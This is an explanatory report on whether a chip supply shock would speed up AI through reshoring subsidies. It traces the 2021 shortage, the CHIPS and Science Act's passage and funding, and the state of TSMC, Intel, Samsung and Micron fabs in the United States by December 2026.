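# Could a chip supply crisis speed up AI in the long run? Reshoring and subsidies after supply shocks

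## What does the argument claim?

The argument is that a short crisis in chip supply would slow artificial intelligence (AI) at first but speed it up later. Companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. If a war, a blockade or an earthquake stopped the supply, AI developers would have to make do with the chips they already had. On this argument, alarmed governments would then pay for spare chip factories. The factories would outlast the crisis, and AI would end up with more compute (the computing capacity available for training and running AI models) than if the crisis had never happened. The usual precedent is the chip shortage of 2021, after which the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories.

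### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. In its factories, or fabs, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. According to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the process takes more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, uses as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

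AI accelerators need leading-edge chips, which come from the newest manufacturing processes. Most chips in a car are mature-node chips, which come from older processes and different equipment, so a fab that supplies carmakers cannot simply switch to making AI chips.

Besides the processor, an accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes TSMC's version, CoWoS, in which the processor and memory sit side by side on a thin silicon layer that carries the wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. The finished accelerators go into servers, which are installed in data centers with fast networking.

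Several countries supply parts of this chain. Ford writes in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* that American firms have nearly 90% of the market for designing leading-edge processors. The Netherlands and Japan supply manufacturing equipment, and Japanese firms supply much of the silicon and the light-sensitive coatings. But two of the hardest steps happen mostly in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), TSMC does nearly all leading-edge wafer fabrication and packaging, while South Korea hosts two of the three main memory makers. Thornhill (2026), in *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom*, puts Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge chips above 90%.

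The argument needs a crisis about as severe as missiles hitting a fab or a blockade keeping chips on Taiwan, which high profit margins can't protect a chipmaker against. Some supply shocks fall short of that. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70% and blocked a region that supplies a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Epoch AI still thought AI chip production was unlikely to stop. Chipmakers earn so much that they can outbid almost anyone for what they need. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024, for example, was roughly $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue.

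### The five links

Taken apart, the argument has five links.

1. The shock causes a political response: governments decide to pay for chip production at home or in friendly countries.
2. The response pays for additional capacity, meaning capacity that exists only because of the policy. Capacity that companies move from elsewhere, or had planned anyway, does not count.
3. That capacity suits AI chips.
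4. It arrives soon enough.
5. The later gain outweighs the early loss.

If any link fails, the argument fails. This is easy to lose sight of, since each step sounds reasonable on its own. Someone who gave every link a 70% chance, assuming the links before it held, should give the whole chain about 17%. (The 70% is purely for illustration.)

The political response has the best precedent. Ford suggests that the 2021 shortage may have mattered less for its direct effects than for drawing attention to American dependence on foreign chips. But instead of building fabs, governments could stockpile chips, which Ford also recommends, or ration them. A wartime political response to a chip crisis could even destroy compute. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on fabs and data centers if American or Chinese leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive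 in the middle of a conflict.

It is harder to tell whether the money adds capacity. Reshoring can mean moving existing production back to the home country or building new production there, and the difference matters for the argument. An analyst named Lovely told The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper, that the migration away from Taiwan "will happen through new capacity, not movement of existing operations". But new capacity in one country may not increase the world's total. TSMC could keep every Taiwanese fab running and build its next one in Arizona instead of Taiwan, leaving the world with as many fabs as it would have had anyway.

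Cost also weakens the argument. Ford cites an industry estimate that a new American fab costs 25–50% more than an Asian one over ten years. At that rate, the same money buys a fifth to a third less capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Onshoring Semiconductor Production* warns that this kind of industrial policy could raise prices and reduce innovation. A subsidy can cover the extra cost, but then part of it pays for location and only the rest adds capacity.

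Another difficulty is that redundant capacity, which is built to keep supply going if another site goes down, adds to the world's total only if that site comes back. If the crisis is a blockade that ends after six months, Taiwan's fabs resume work, any new fabs abroad add to their output, and the total may well rise. But if Taiwan's fabs are destroyed, the first years of new building only replace lost capacity. A crisis bad enough to make every government spend more is also more likely to destroy those fabs. The argument is therefore strongest for a crisis that is serious enough to change budgets but leaves Taiwan's fabs able to resume production.

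Making more AI chips takes packaging and memory as well as leading-edge fabs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, which do the calculating. Under those conditions, another leading-edge fab would have added few accelerators without matching increases in packaging and memory. Epoch AI also finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of these companies' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processor dies stayed near 13–14%.

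A cutoff of Taiwan would be different because it would make both leading-edge wafers and packaging scarce. By the 12% figure, most leading-edge wafers go into phones and other products, so AI developers could get more of the wafers that fabs outside Taiwan still produced if they outbid other buyers. That would reduce the early loss for AI but would not add any capacity.

The argument also depends on new capacity arriving soon enough. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that production would shift after an invasion to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad, but only over years. Other fabs would have no free capacity, and engineers need a long time to adapt a design to a different manufacturing process and get most of the resulting chips to work. Even in peacetime, TSMC scheduled production at its first Arizona fab for 2024, four years after announcing it. How soon the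 capacity is needed depends on what the compute is for. If the years that matter most for AI come before the new capacity does, that capacity does little to support the argument.

Even if all of this goes well, a fab that opens in the sixth year after a crisis comes too late to supply the chips missing from the first five, or to allow the research that people would have run on them. The last link requires the later surplus to make up for these losses, which the other four links don't guarantee.

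### Who holds the argument?

Nobody seems to have published the full argument, so it has to be pieced together from separate claims by people who were mostly making a different point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) covers much of the middle of the argument. It says that government subsidies can offset the higher cost of making AI chips at home, and that domestic manufacturing can expand a nation's supply of them. But it recommends domestic manufacturing as a precaution against an invasion of Taiwan, which it expects to cut the West off from new AI chips. It does not suggest that the invasion would leave anyone with more chips.

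Ford describes subsidised American production as an insurance policy that could also serve as "the nucleus of scalable supplementary capacities". The word "scalable" offers the argument some support. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, which sums up the same research project, is more restrained. It recommends a "modest amount" of new capacity and says officials should judge the CHIPS Act's manufacturing subsidies mainly by how far they reduce the short-term cost of a sudden disruption. Insurance limits a loss, and neither text claims that a disruption would leave the United States better off than if it had not happened.

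The closest match to the full question is *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a market on Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet play money. The bet is on whether a boost from wartime spending would outweigh the damage to chip supply. Traders put the chance of a yes at 18%, but few people had traded, so the number deserves little weight. The market's creator had in mind a boost from military research and development, and did not mention new fabs.

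Most writers who discuss a Taiwan war expect it to slow AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* forecasts a slowdown, and in the strategy games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), China's seizure of TSMC's fabs sets Western AI companies back significantly.

### Three meanings of "higher than before"

Some of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity. "More compute than before" can mean more than the world had just before the crisis, which is nearly certain to come true eventually in a growing industry, with or without a crisis. Another play-money question, Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar ...*, makes this kind of comparison. It compares the calculations per second that a dollar buys ten years after an invasion with what a dollar bought before it. Its handful of traders put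 roughly 80% on an improvement, but that improvement could happen even if the invasion set chips back by many years.

The phrase can also mean that one country has a larger share than before, a measure policy documents often use. Ford reports an industry model from 2020 in which the American share of world chip manufacturing falls from 12% to 10% by 2030 without subsidies, holds at 12% with $20 billion of federal money and rises to 14% with $50 billion. A country's share can rise even if total production stays flat or falls. The country that gains share may also not be the United States. One reader commenting on *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely* guesses, very tentatively, that China would hold a larger share of high-end chips once the world had rebuilt its supply chain. A larger share of manufacturing also doesn't necessarily mean more compute for a country's AI companies. American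 companies already buy accelerators from Taiwan, and if they replace one of those with an accelerator made in Arizona, they still have the same number.

A crisis speeds up AI in the long run only if chip capacity eventually rises above what it would have been at the same date without the crisis.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose the world makes 100 units of AI chips a year, 10 of them in the United States, and both figures would grow by 20% a year without a crisis. Then a crisis stops most of Taiwan's output in the first year, and a generous American subsidy programme follows.

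| Year | World, no crisis | World, after crisis | US fabs, no crisis | US fabs, after crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 173 | 120 | 17 | 30 |
| 5 | 249 | 220 | 25 | 55 |

By the fifth year, the world makes 29 fewer units of chips than it would have without the crisis, and its output has been lower than it would have been in every year since the crisis. This is true even though the world makes more than twice as many chips as before the crisis, the American share has risen from 10% to 25%, and American fabs make more than double what they would have otherwise.

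Once a crisis has happened, nobody can observe the path without it. One commenter on the Manifold question wrote that it is "not really possible to know the counterfactual". The no-crisis path has to be estimated, and a common mistake is to underestimate it by assuming that governments and companies would have done nothing. TechSpot reports that the US government has agreed to take a 10% stake in Intel, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wants about 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to move to the United States. He has told companies to buy half their chips from American fabs or face 100% tariffs on imports. The government is taking these steps even though Taiwan's chip supply has not been cut off, so any capacity that results belongs to the no-crisis path. Only capacity beyond that could be attributed to a future crisis.

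The crossover date is when capacity after a crisis overtakes capacity on the no-crisis path, if it ever does. In the example, this has not happened by year five. If capacity then grew by 30% a year in the crisis scenario and 20% a year in the no-crisis scenario, the crossover would come in year seven. If both grew by 20% a year, it would never come.

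## How did the 2021 chip shortage lead to the CHIPS Act?

The CHIPS Act is the main precedent for the argument's first step, that a supply shock makes governments subsidize chip production. The shortage helped the Act get funded, but American politicians had drawn up the plan before carmakers ran short of chips, mainly because they worried about China, and Congress nearly didn't fund it.

### How the shortage came about

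When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cut their orders for parts, including chips. They kept small inventories to save money, so they would have few spare chips if sales recovered early. Meanwhile, people stuck at home were buying computers, televisions and kitchen appliances. In *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act*, Rinehart and Kirchhoff write that stimulus cheques, new game consoles and cryptocurrency mining also pushed up demand. Electronics makers took the chips that carmakers had given up. Ford writes that Chinese firms such as Huawei were also hoarding chips because they expected more American sanctions. By the time car sales recovered in late 2020, chipmakers had already promised their output to other customers.

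Chipmakers could not quickly make more chips. The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, a survey of more than 150 companies published in January 2022, found that fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for machinery that needs regular maintenance. Even a chip made with an older process takes about 18 weeks to reach the market. Rinehart and Kirchhoff report that TSMC had also retired its machines for one old process because demand was weak, and suppliers of car chips then had to rework their designs for a newer one.

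The shortage worsened in February 2021, when a winter storm in Texas shut several fabs, and again in March, when a fire at a Renesas fab in Japan stopped its production of car chips for three months. The average lead time for chips, normally twelve weeks, had reached fifteen weeks by January 2021 and seventeen by March.

As buyers used up their stocks, the median inventory of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. With so few chips in stock, an American factory might have to stop work and send its workers home if an overseas fab closed for two or three weeks.

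The worst shortages were in mature-node chips, which are made with older manufacturing processes. The industry labels processes by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and the leading edge at the time was about 5. The Department of Commerce found the most serious problems in microcontrollers (the small processors that run things like car windows) made at 40 to 250 nanometres, and in analog chips made at 40 to 800. Demand for advanced chips was also high, but the shortage of older chips is what stopped the car factories. The 2021 shortage is therefore weak evidence of how AI developers would cope with a cutoff of leading-edge chips.

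### What the shortage cost

The consulting firm AlixPartners forecast in *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) that carmakers worldwide would lose $210 billion in revenue that year and make 7.7 million fewer vehicles. Four months earlier, it had forecast losses about half as large in both revenue and production.

The new numbers soon became standard. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used them in January 2022, in the Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*, and the department later gave 7.7 million cars as the actual loss. AlixPartners had predicted exactly that number with three months of the year still to go, so the department was probably repeating the forecast, not reporting a count. Lost revenue also overstates the harm to carmakers, because they don't have to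 pay for the parts and labour in cars they never build.

The department estimated that the shortage cut American GDP by $240 billion in 2021. Financial Advisor's *Biden Aide Says Semiconductor Shortage Cost 1% of U.S. GDP* reported that Brian Deese, then President Biden's chief economic adviser, put the loss at "a full percentage point". The two estimates are roughly equal, since GDP was between $23 and $24 trillion that year. Both came from an administration that was then asking Congress for chip subsidies.

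A subsidy of about $52 billion would have been cheap if it had prevented a loss of $240 billion, but it is unclear whether it would have. Ford thinks pickup trucks would still have been backlogged in 2021 even if the United States had made all its own chips. Kannan and Feldgoise (2022), in *After the CHIPS Act*, see more merit in the subsidy, because full fabs were a bottleneck and new ones would add capacity. But they also point out that a fab in Ohio does not stop carmakers from cancelling orders for chips they later need.

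### What came before the shortage

Bruce Andrews, a deputy commerce secretary under President Obama who later ran government affairs at Intel, traces the Act back to 2015. That year China announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that gave chips high priority. In ChinaTalk's *Chips Act Lore + a Department of Competitiveness*, he recalls meeting American chip executives that November. They had always told the government to stay out of their way, but now he saw "a sense of fear in their eyes". By his account, the federal government had two experts on the industry at the time.

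Andrews says the subsidy started with TSMC. Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in the first Trump administration, wanted the company to build in Arizona, but TSMC said building there cost far more than in Taiwan, where it also got government help. *Architect of CHIPS Act Speaks on Its Impact* (Patterson, 2022) dates the resulting agreement for a $12 billion fab to May 2020.

A month later, senators from both parties introduced the CHIPS for America Act. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors* (2020), it offered a 40% tax credit for chip factories and equipment, $10 billion to match state and local incentives, and billions more for research. Michael McCaul, a House sponsor, said the country had to act because the Chinese Communist Party "aims to dominate the entire semiconductor supply chain". None of the sponsors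 quoted in the announcement mentioned a shortage. In *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's lobby, welcomed the bill as an answer to other countries' subsidies.

The order of events looks like this:

| Date | Chip policy | Chip market |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC agrees to build in Arizona | Car sales have collapsed; carmakers have cut orders |
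| June 2020 | Senators introduce the CHIPS for America Act | Electronics makers take up the spare chips |
| September 2020 | An industry report models a $50 billion subsidy | Fabs run at over 90% of capacity |
| January 2021 | The subsidy programme becomes law, without money | Lead times reach fifteen weeks |
| June 2021 | The Senate votes for $52 billion | Lead times have reached seventeen weeks |
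| February 2022 | The House passes its own version | Buyers have reported under five days' stock of the scarcest chips |
| August 2022 | President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act | The worst of the shortage is over |

Congress sets up a programme with an authorization and pays for it with a separate appropriation. It authorized the chip programme in the annual defense act, which it passed in December 2020 and which became law in January 2021. Rinehart and Kirchhoff take the programme's inclusion in that act as a sign that nobody on the defense committees objected, and that the defense community had accepted the idea before other politicians did.

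Even the size of the subsidy seems to predate the shortage. Ford traces the Senate's $52 billion to the industry report of September 2020.

So the shortage did not produce the plan or the first Arizona fab, and it probably did not produce the sum. John Cornyn, who introduced the Senate bill with Warner, went further and said the Trump administration had asked Congress before COVID to act on chips (Office of Sen. John Cornyn, *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom*, 2026). He said this six years later while praising his own law, but the documents from 2020 fit his account.

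### How the money got through Congress

The case that the shortage led to the appropriation is stronger. Kannan and Feldgoise write that the idea of making more chips at home gained support while car factories were idle. In January 2022, Raimondo blamed the lack of chips for high car prices, which she said had driven a third of the previous year's inflation, and called on Congress to pass the $52 billion as soon as possible.

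But the shortage did not move Congress quickly. AP's *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill* (2022), based on interviews with 11 officials, most of them anonymous, describes an issue that stayed mostly in the background in early 2021, while Biden worked on pandemic relief and infrastructure, and gained attention as inflation rose. After the Senate vote in June 2021, the House took eight months to pass its own version, and the two then had to be reconciled. Ford dates the shortage to 2021 and early 2022, so Congress gave its final approval after the worst had passed.

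The same officials had also attended briefings on what would happen if China invaded Taiwan or closed its shipping lanes. The shortage gave them a small, familiar example of what a much larger cutoff might do. They recruited former Trump officials, including Pompeo, to help find Republican votes. Chipmakers also applied pressure. Intel postponed its first Ohio fab in June 2022 because the bill had not passed, and Micron and others threatened to drop their American plans.

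Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported chip subsidies, but at the end of June he promised to block them as long as Democrats pursued a separate package on climate, drug prices and taxes. On July 14 Joe Manchin, a Democrat whose vote the package needed, said he largely opposed it. Republicans assumed the package had failed and felt free to support the chip bill, which passed the Senate 64–33 on July 27. Four hours later, Manchin announced that he had agreed to a version of the package.

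The Senate vote therefore fell on the last day of a thirteen-day window. The bill got 64 votes, four more than most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and the Republicans who felt tricked afterwards could easily have eliminated that margin. The House was less of an obstacle than it looked. Republican leaders tried to stop the bill, but it passed 243–187 with 24 Republican votes, and would still have passed 219–211 if all 24 had voted no.

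Biden signed the Act on August 9. The White House titled its fact sheet for the signing *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains, and Counter China* (2022).

On this evidence, rivalry with China led to the plan, and the shortage helped to get it funded, perhaps sooner than it would have been otherwise. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because Huawei's hoarding, which added to the shortage, was a reaction to American sanctions. No one can say whether Congress would have funded the plan without the shortage. There is a fair chance that it would have funded something, since it had already authorised a programme, a TSMC fab was under way and both parties supported the China policy. The no-crisis path therefore includes whatever Congress would have funded anyway.

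### What the Act pays for

News reports often give the size of the law as $280 billion, but about $200 billion of that is for research, workforce and economic development programmes spread over a decade. The part for chips is $52.7 billion, which the Senate Commerce Committee presented as money to carry out the chip provisions of the earlier defense act:

- $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, mostly grants to companies that build or expand fabs
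- $11 billion for research and development
- $2.7 billion for smaller purposes, including $2 billion for the Department of Defense

Companies can also claim a tax credit worth 25% of what they invest in chip manufacturing. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025, for factories and equipment that go into service from 2026. The credit has no fixed budget, so its cost depends on how much companies build. Rinehart and Kirchhoff give an estimate of $24 billion. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Todd Fisher, former chief investment officer of the government's CHIPS office, puts the grants and the credit together at $100 billion. If that round number is about right, the credit accounts for some $60 billion, more than the grants.

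Most of the grant money was meant for more advanced chips than the ones that ran short. Ford reports $28 billion for leading-edge processors and memory, and roughly $10 billion for mature and current-generation chips and for suppliers. The law reserves only $2 billion for mature chips. Mike Schmidt, who directed the CHIPS office, calls this a floor and says his team wanted to spend more than that anyway. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, he explains why Congress passed the Act by citing the country's falling share of chipmaking and its dependence on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, without mentioning the car factories.

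The case for focusing on leading-edge chips was about Taiwan from the beginning. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, opens with the chip shortage but bases his recommendations on where the fabs are. Taiwan had about 85% of the world's capacity for 5-nanometre processors and the United States had none, so he wanted at least $23 billion to go to leading-edge processors and any money left over to go to older ones.

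This was lucky for AI. If Congress had spent the money on the chips that were scarce, AI developers would have gained almost nothing, and the CHIPS Act would be a poor precedent for the argument's third link, that the new capacity suits AI chips. But nobody was planning for AI demand. The Act passed three months before ChatGPT came out, and Schmidt told Lawfare that mobile phones were still the main source of demand for leading-edge chips at the time.

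### How much of it was chance?

Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, thinks luck played a large part in the passage of the CHIPS Act. He told Schmidt and Fisher that if the years from 2018 to 2022 were rerun thirty times, the act would happen "maybe two or three times". He calls its passage a random confluence of an intellectual effort and COVID. He gave the estimate in passing and without a method, but he has followed chip policy closely, and the events of July 2022 make his view easy to understand.

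Two or three out of thirty is 7–10%. Using 10% instead of 70% for the first link would lower the illustrative estimate for the whole argument from 17% to about 2%.

This would be too harsh, because Schneider was answering a slightly different question. His reruns start in 2018, before the pandemic, so many of them would contain no chip shortage. Suppose, to invent a number, that the shortage happened in only six of the thirty, and that the Act passed only in some of those six. Then a shortage would have led to the Act between a third and half of the time. The argument depends on the chance of subsidies given a shock, which Schneider's guess does not provide.

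There are other reasons to think the first link is stronger than 10%. Without the CHIPS Act, Congress might still have passed a tax credit on its own, or a smaller grant programme a year or two later. McConnell was using the bill as leverage against a different one, and bills blocked for that reason can come back. A cutoff of Taiwan would also be a far bigger shock than the one in 2021, and harder for Congress to ignore. Andrews complains that Congress now tends to legislate only when there is a crisis, a tendency that would strengthen the first link.

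However, the CHIPS Act is a single case, and people cite it because it passed. Shortages that end without legislation leave no law to cite. The case is also unusual because the programme was already law when the shortage hit. Without an existing plan, a shock might lead to hearings and a stockpile, or to a subsidy that arrives much later. A chip shock seems to make subsidies more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them.

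### Subsidies in Europe, Japan and South Korea

Other countries also subsidized fabs after the shortage, which at first sight makes chance a less convincing explanation. Japan's parliament approved subsidies for chip factories in December 2021. The European Commission proposed a European Chips Act in February 2022, and AP reports that France announced a new fab with European support while the American bill was still stalled in the Senate. In March 2023, South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers from 8% to 15%.

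These decisions were not very separate, so they do not amount to several more cases of a shock followed by subsidies. Japan and the European Union moved before Biden signed the Act, but the Senate had already voted for $52 billion and the law was widely expected. South Korea's increase came afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* describes some foreign support for the industry as long-standing and some as adopted specifically in response to the American law. Much of the older support is in Asia, where by Andrews's account Taiwan, South Korea and China had been helping their chipmakers for thirty years. That help was one of the reasons Congress acted.

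So governments were reacting to the shortage, to China and to each other, and the dates alone can't show how much each of these mattered. Because governments react to each other, a shock in one country could set off several rounds of subsidies around the world, with more money in total than any government would have spent alone. But Kannan and Feldgoise worry about a subsidy race in which each country supports only its own industry. Governments that bid against each other could end up paying more for the same fabs.

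## What had the subsidies built by late 2026?

By early December 2026, more than four years after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, TSMC had one fab making leading-edge chips in Arizona and was installing machines in a second. Intel was also making leading-edge chips there, mostly for itself. Samsung had a new fab in Texas that hadn't started production, and Micron was building memory fabs in Idaho and New York. Companies had announced much more, often without a start date.

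### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the oldest of these projects and the most important for AI.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces a $12 billion fab |
| April 2021 | Construction starts |
| December 2022 | TSMC announces a second fab, due by 2026, and raises its planned spending to $40 billion |
| November 2024 | The Department of Commerce finalises $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for three fabs |
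| Late 2024 | The first fab starts making 4-nanometre chips |
| March 2025 | TSMC pledges another $100 billion, for a total of $165 billion |
| Spring 2025 | TSMC breaks ground on the third fab |
| January 2026 | TSMC is seeking permits for a fourth fab and a packaging plant |
| July 2026 | TSMC pledges another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion |
| October 2026 | The second fab's building is finished and machines are going in |
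| Third quarter of 2027 | Planned: volume production in the second fab |
| September 2027 | Planned: first machines move into the third fab |

Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion* reports the grant and the project's early dates. TSMC's first Arizona fab opened in the year the company had originally planned, though only just. In July 2026, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, described the fab as still increasing its output and already contributing to profits.

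The second fab has had a less steady schedule. When The Sun Daily's *Biden hails giant semiconductor project in Arizona* reported the announcement in 2022, TSMC expected to finish it by 2026. The date later slipped to 2028. In January 2026 TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027, because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, narrowed this to the third quarter in October, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports. (The Tribune also had machines going into the third fab in 2026, a year before the date Chen gives. It may have confused the third fab with the second.)

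Most of the $265 billion is for later fabs. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the eventual total at ten fabs and two packaging plants, but TSMC has given no timetable and says the pace will depend on demand. HotHardware relays a report, attributed to unnamed suppliers, that the total will be twelve fabs and four packaging plants, which TSMC has not confirmed.

TSMC may also build in Texas. In November 2026, one of its subsidiaries asked the state to limit property taxes on a $22.6 billion fab site in Brazos County. Construction would begin in 2027 and production in 2031, according to *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Downing, 2026). TSMC has not committed to the project. In the filing, the subsidiary calls the tax limit a deciding factor and names Arizona as a rival site, according to CNA's *TSMC unit seeks Texas property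 tax limit*. But applicants have to show they are considering other sites, so any company would say something similar, as Mencinger (2026) points out in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*.

Samsung made a bigger filing in Texas in 2022, when it applied for tax breaks on 11 plants that would cost almost $200 billion. It told the state that it had no specific plans to build them and that even the first would not operate until about 2034 (Taipei Times, *Samsung eyes expansion of its facilities in Texas*, 2022). A tax filing is therefore weak evidence that a company will build anything.

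### How long does a fab take, and what does it cost?

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to production. The second will take a little longer if it keeps to its current schedule. Samsung started building its new Texas fab in 2022 and plans volume production in 2027. So a company can expect to wait four and a half to five years for a leading-edge fab in the United States. By that estimate, a company that decided to build one after mid-2026 will start production in 2031 or later.

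Fabs for older kinds of chips can be quicker to bring into production. Bach reports in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site* that Texas Instruments, which makes mature-node chips, broke ground in Sherman, Texas, in 2022. The fab was producing chips by December 2025.

Constructing the building takes up much of the time needed to open a fab. TSMC's second fab should reach volume production less than a year after machine installation. Texas Instruments has a second Sherman fab largely in place and says it could start production there quickly if demand picked up. The building also costs less than the equipment. Downing reports that tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion in the Texas filing. A government could therefore remove several years of delay by paying for empty buildings, at well under half the price of finished fabs. It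 would still need machines when a crisis came, at the same time as everyone else.

American fabs also cost more. Ford cites an estimate of 25–50% more over ten years, which predates the first chips from Arizona. The subsidies are large enough to make up much of the difference. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant is about 10% of the $65 billion it planned to spend on three fabs. The CHIPS Act's tax credit can return another 25% of qualifying investment, or 35% for fabs that go into service from 2026, as TSMC's second and third will. But neither subsidy covers ten years of wages and electricity, which the estimate includes. The first fab is profitable, so TSMC can bear the extra cost with subsidies and at today's chip prices, but the profits don't show how large that cost is.

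### Intel, Samsung and Micron

Intel's plans have slipped the most. In 2022 it said its first Ohio fab would produce chips in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*, Intel now plans to finish construction in 2030 and start operations that year or the next. A second Ohio fab would follow in 2032. Intel slowed the work to match demand from customers.

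Intel is doing better in Arizona, where it has been making chips with its newest process, 18A, since 2025. It plans to open another fab there, Fab 62, by the end of 2028. But it is struggling to find customers. UA.News' *Intel installs first large load-bearing truss at Ohio factory*, citing CNBC, reports no major outside customer for the 18A chips or for the Ohio factory. Intel's manufacturing division lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and most of its revenue came from Intel itself.

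The government also changed the terms of Intel's award. TechSpot reports that Intel agreed to give the government a 10% stake in exchange for $8.9 billion in CHIPS Act money that it had already been expecting. The deal didn't increase the amount, and it made the money less of a subsidy because existing shareholders had to give up part of their ownership, which a grant wouldn't have required. The stake may help keep an American chipmaker alive, but that doesn't necessarily add capacity.

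Samsung's award is smaller, at up to $4.745 billion, which the government pays out as Samsung reaches construction and production milestones (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*). Samsung had hoped to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in the second half of 2024. Work sped up after Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips in July 2025. In September 2026, CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) reported that trial production would start within weeks, but in November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gave a December start. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) still described the start as a plan. Samsung was due to break ground on a second Taylor fab in November, with production in 2030.

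Micron, which makes memory chips, was awarded up to about $6.2 billion for Idaho and New York. Free Times' *Micron Unveils $10 B Research Campus in Boise to Drive Memory Innovation* (2026) reports two fabs under construction in Boise, at roughly $25 billion each. In New York, state officials say Micron is months ahead of schedule, a claim repeated in Investing News Network's *Micron Invests in New York Critical Minerals Processing With Indium Corporation*. But that schedule is later than the one Micron gave when it announced the site in 2022, which had construction starting in 2024. *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company now plans to spend more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035, and eventually to make 40% of its DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, there.

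At the start of December 2026, the main projects stood as follows.

| Company | Producing | Under construction | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | First Arizona fab | Second and third Arizona fabs; site preparation for a fourth | Later Arizona fabs; Texas |
| Intel | Arizona fab for 18A chips | Fab 62 in Arizona; two fabs in Ohio | – |
| Samsung | No new fab | First Taylor fab, about to start; second, due to break ground in November | – |
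| Micron | No new fab | Two fabs in Boise; first New York fab | Rest of the $250 billion plan |
| Texas Instruments | First Sherman fab | Second Sherman fab, largely in place | Third and fourth Sherman fabs |

### The glut of 2023

The shortage of 2021 gave way to a glut, and most chipmakers stopped needing more fabs soon after Congress passed the subsidies. While chips were scarce, buyers had ordered more than they needed and built up stocks. Then sales of computers and phones fell, and buyers used up those stocks instead of placing new orders. Worldwide chip sales fell about 8% in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Memory makers suffered most, and Micron lost nearly $6 billion in its 2023 financial year.

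The subsidies didn't oblige companies to build on the original schedule, and several waited. Intel slowed construction in Ohio, and Texas Instruments will equip its second Sherman fab once there is enough demand. The glut was only one cause of delay. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for problems at its first fab, and the government didn't finalise TSMC's grant until more than two years after the Act.

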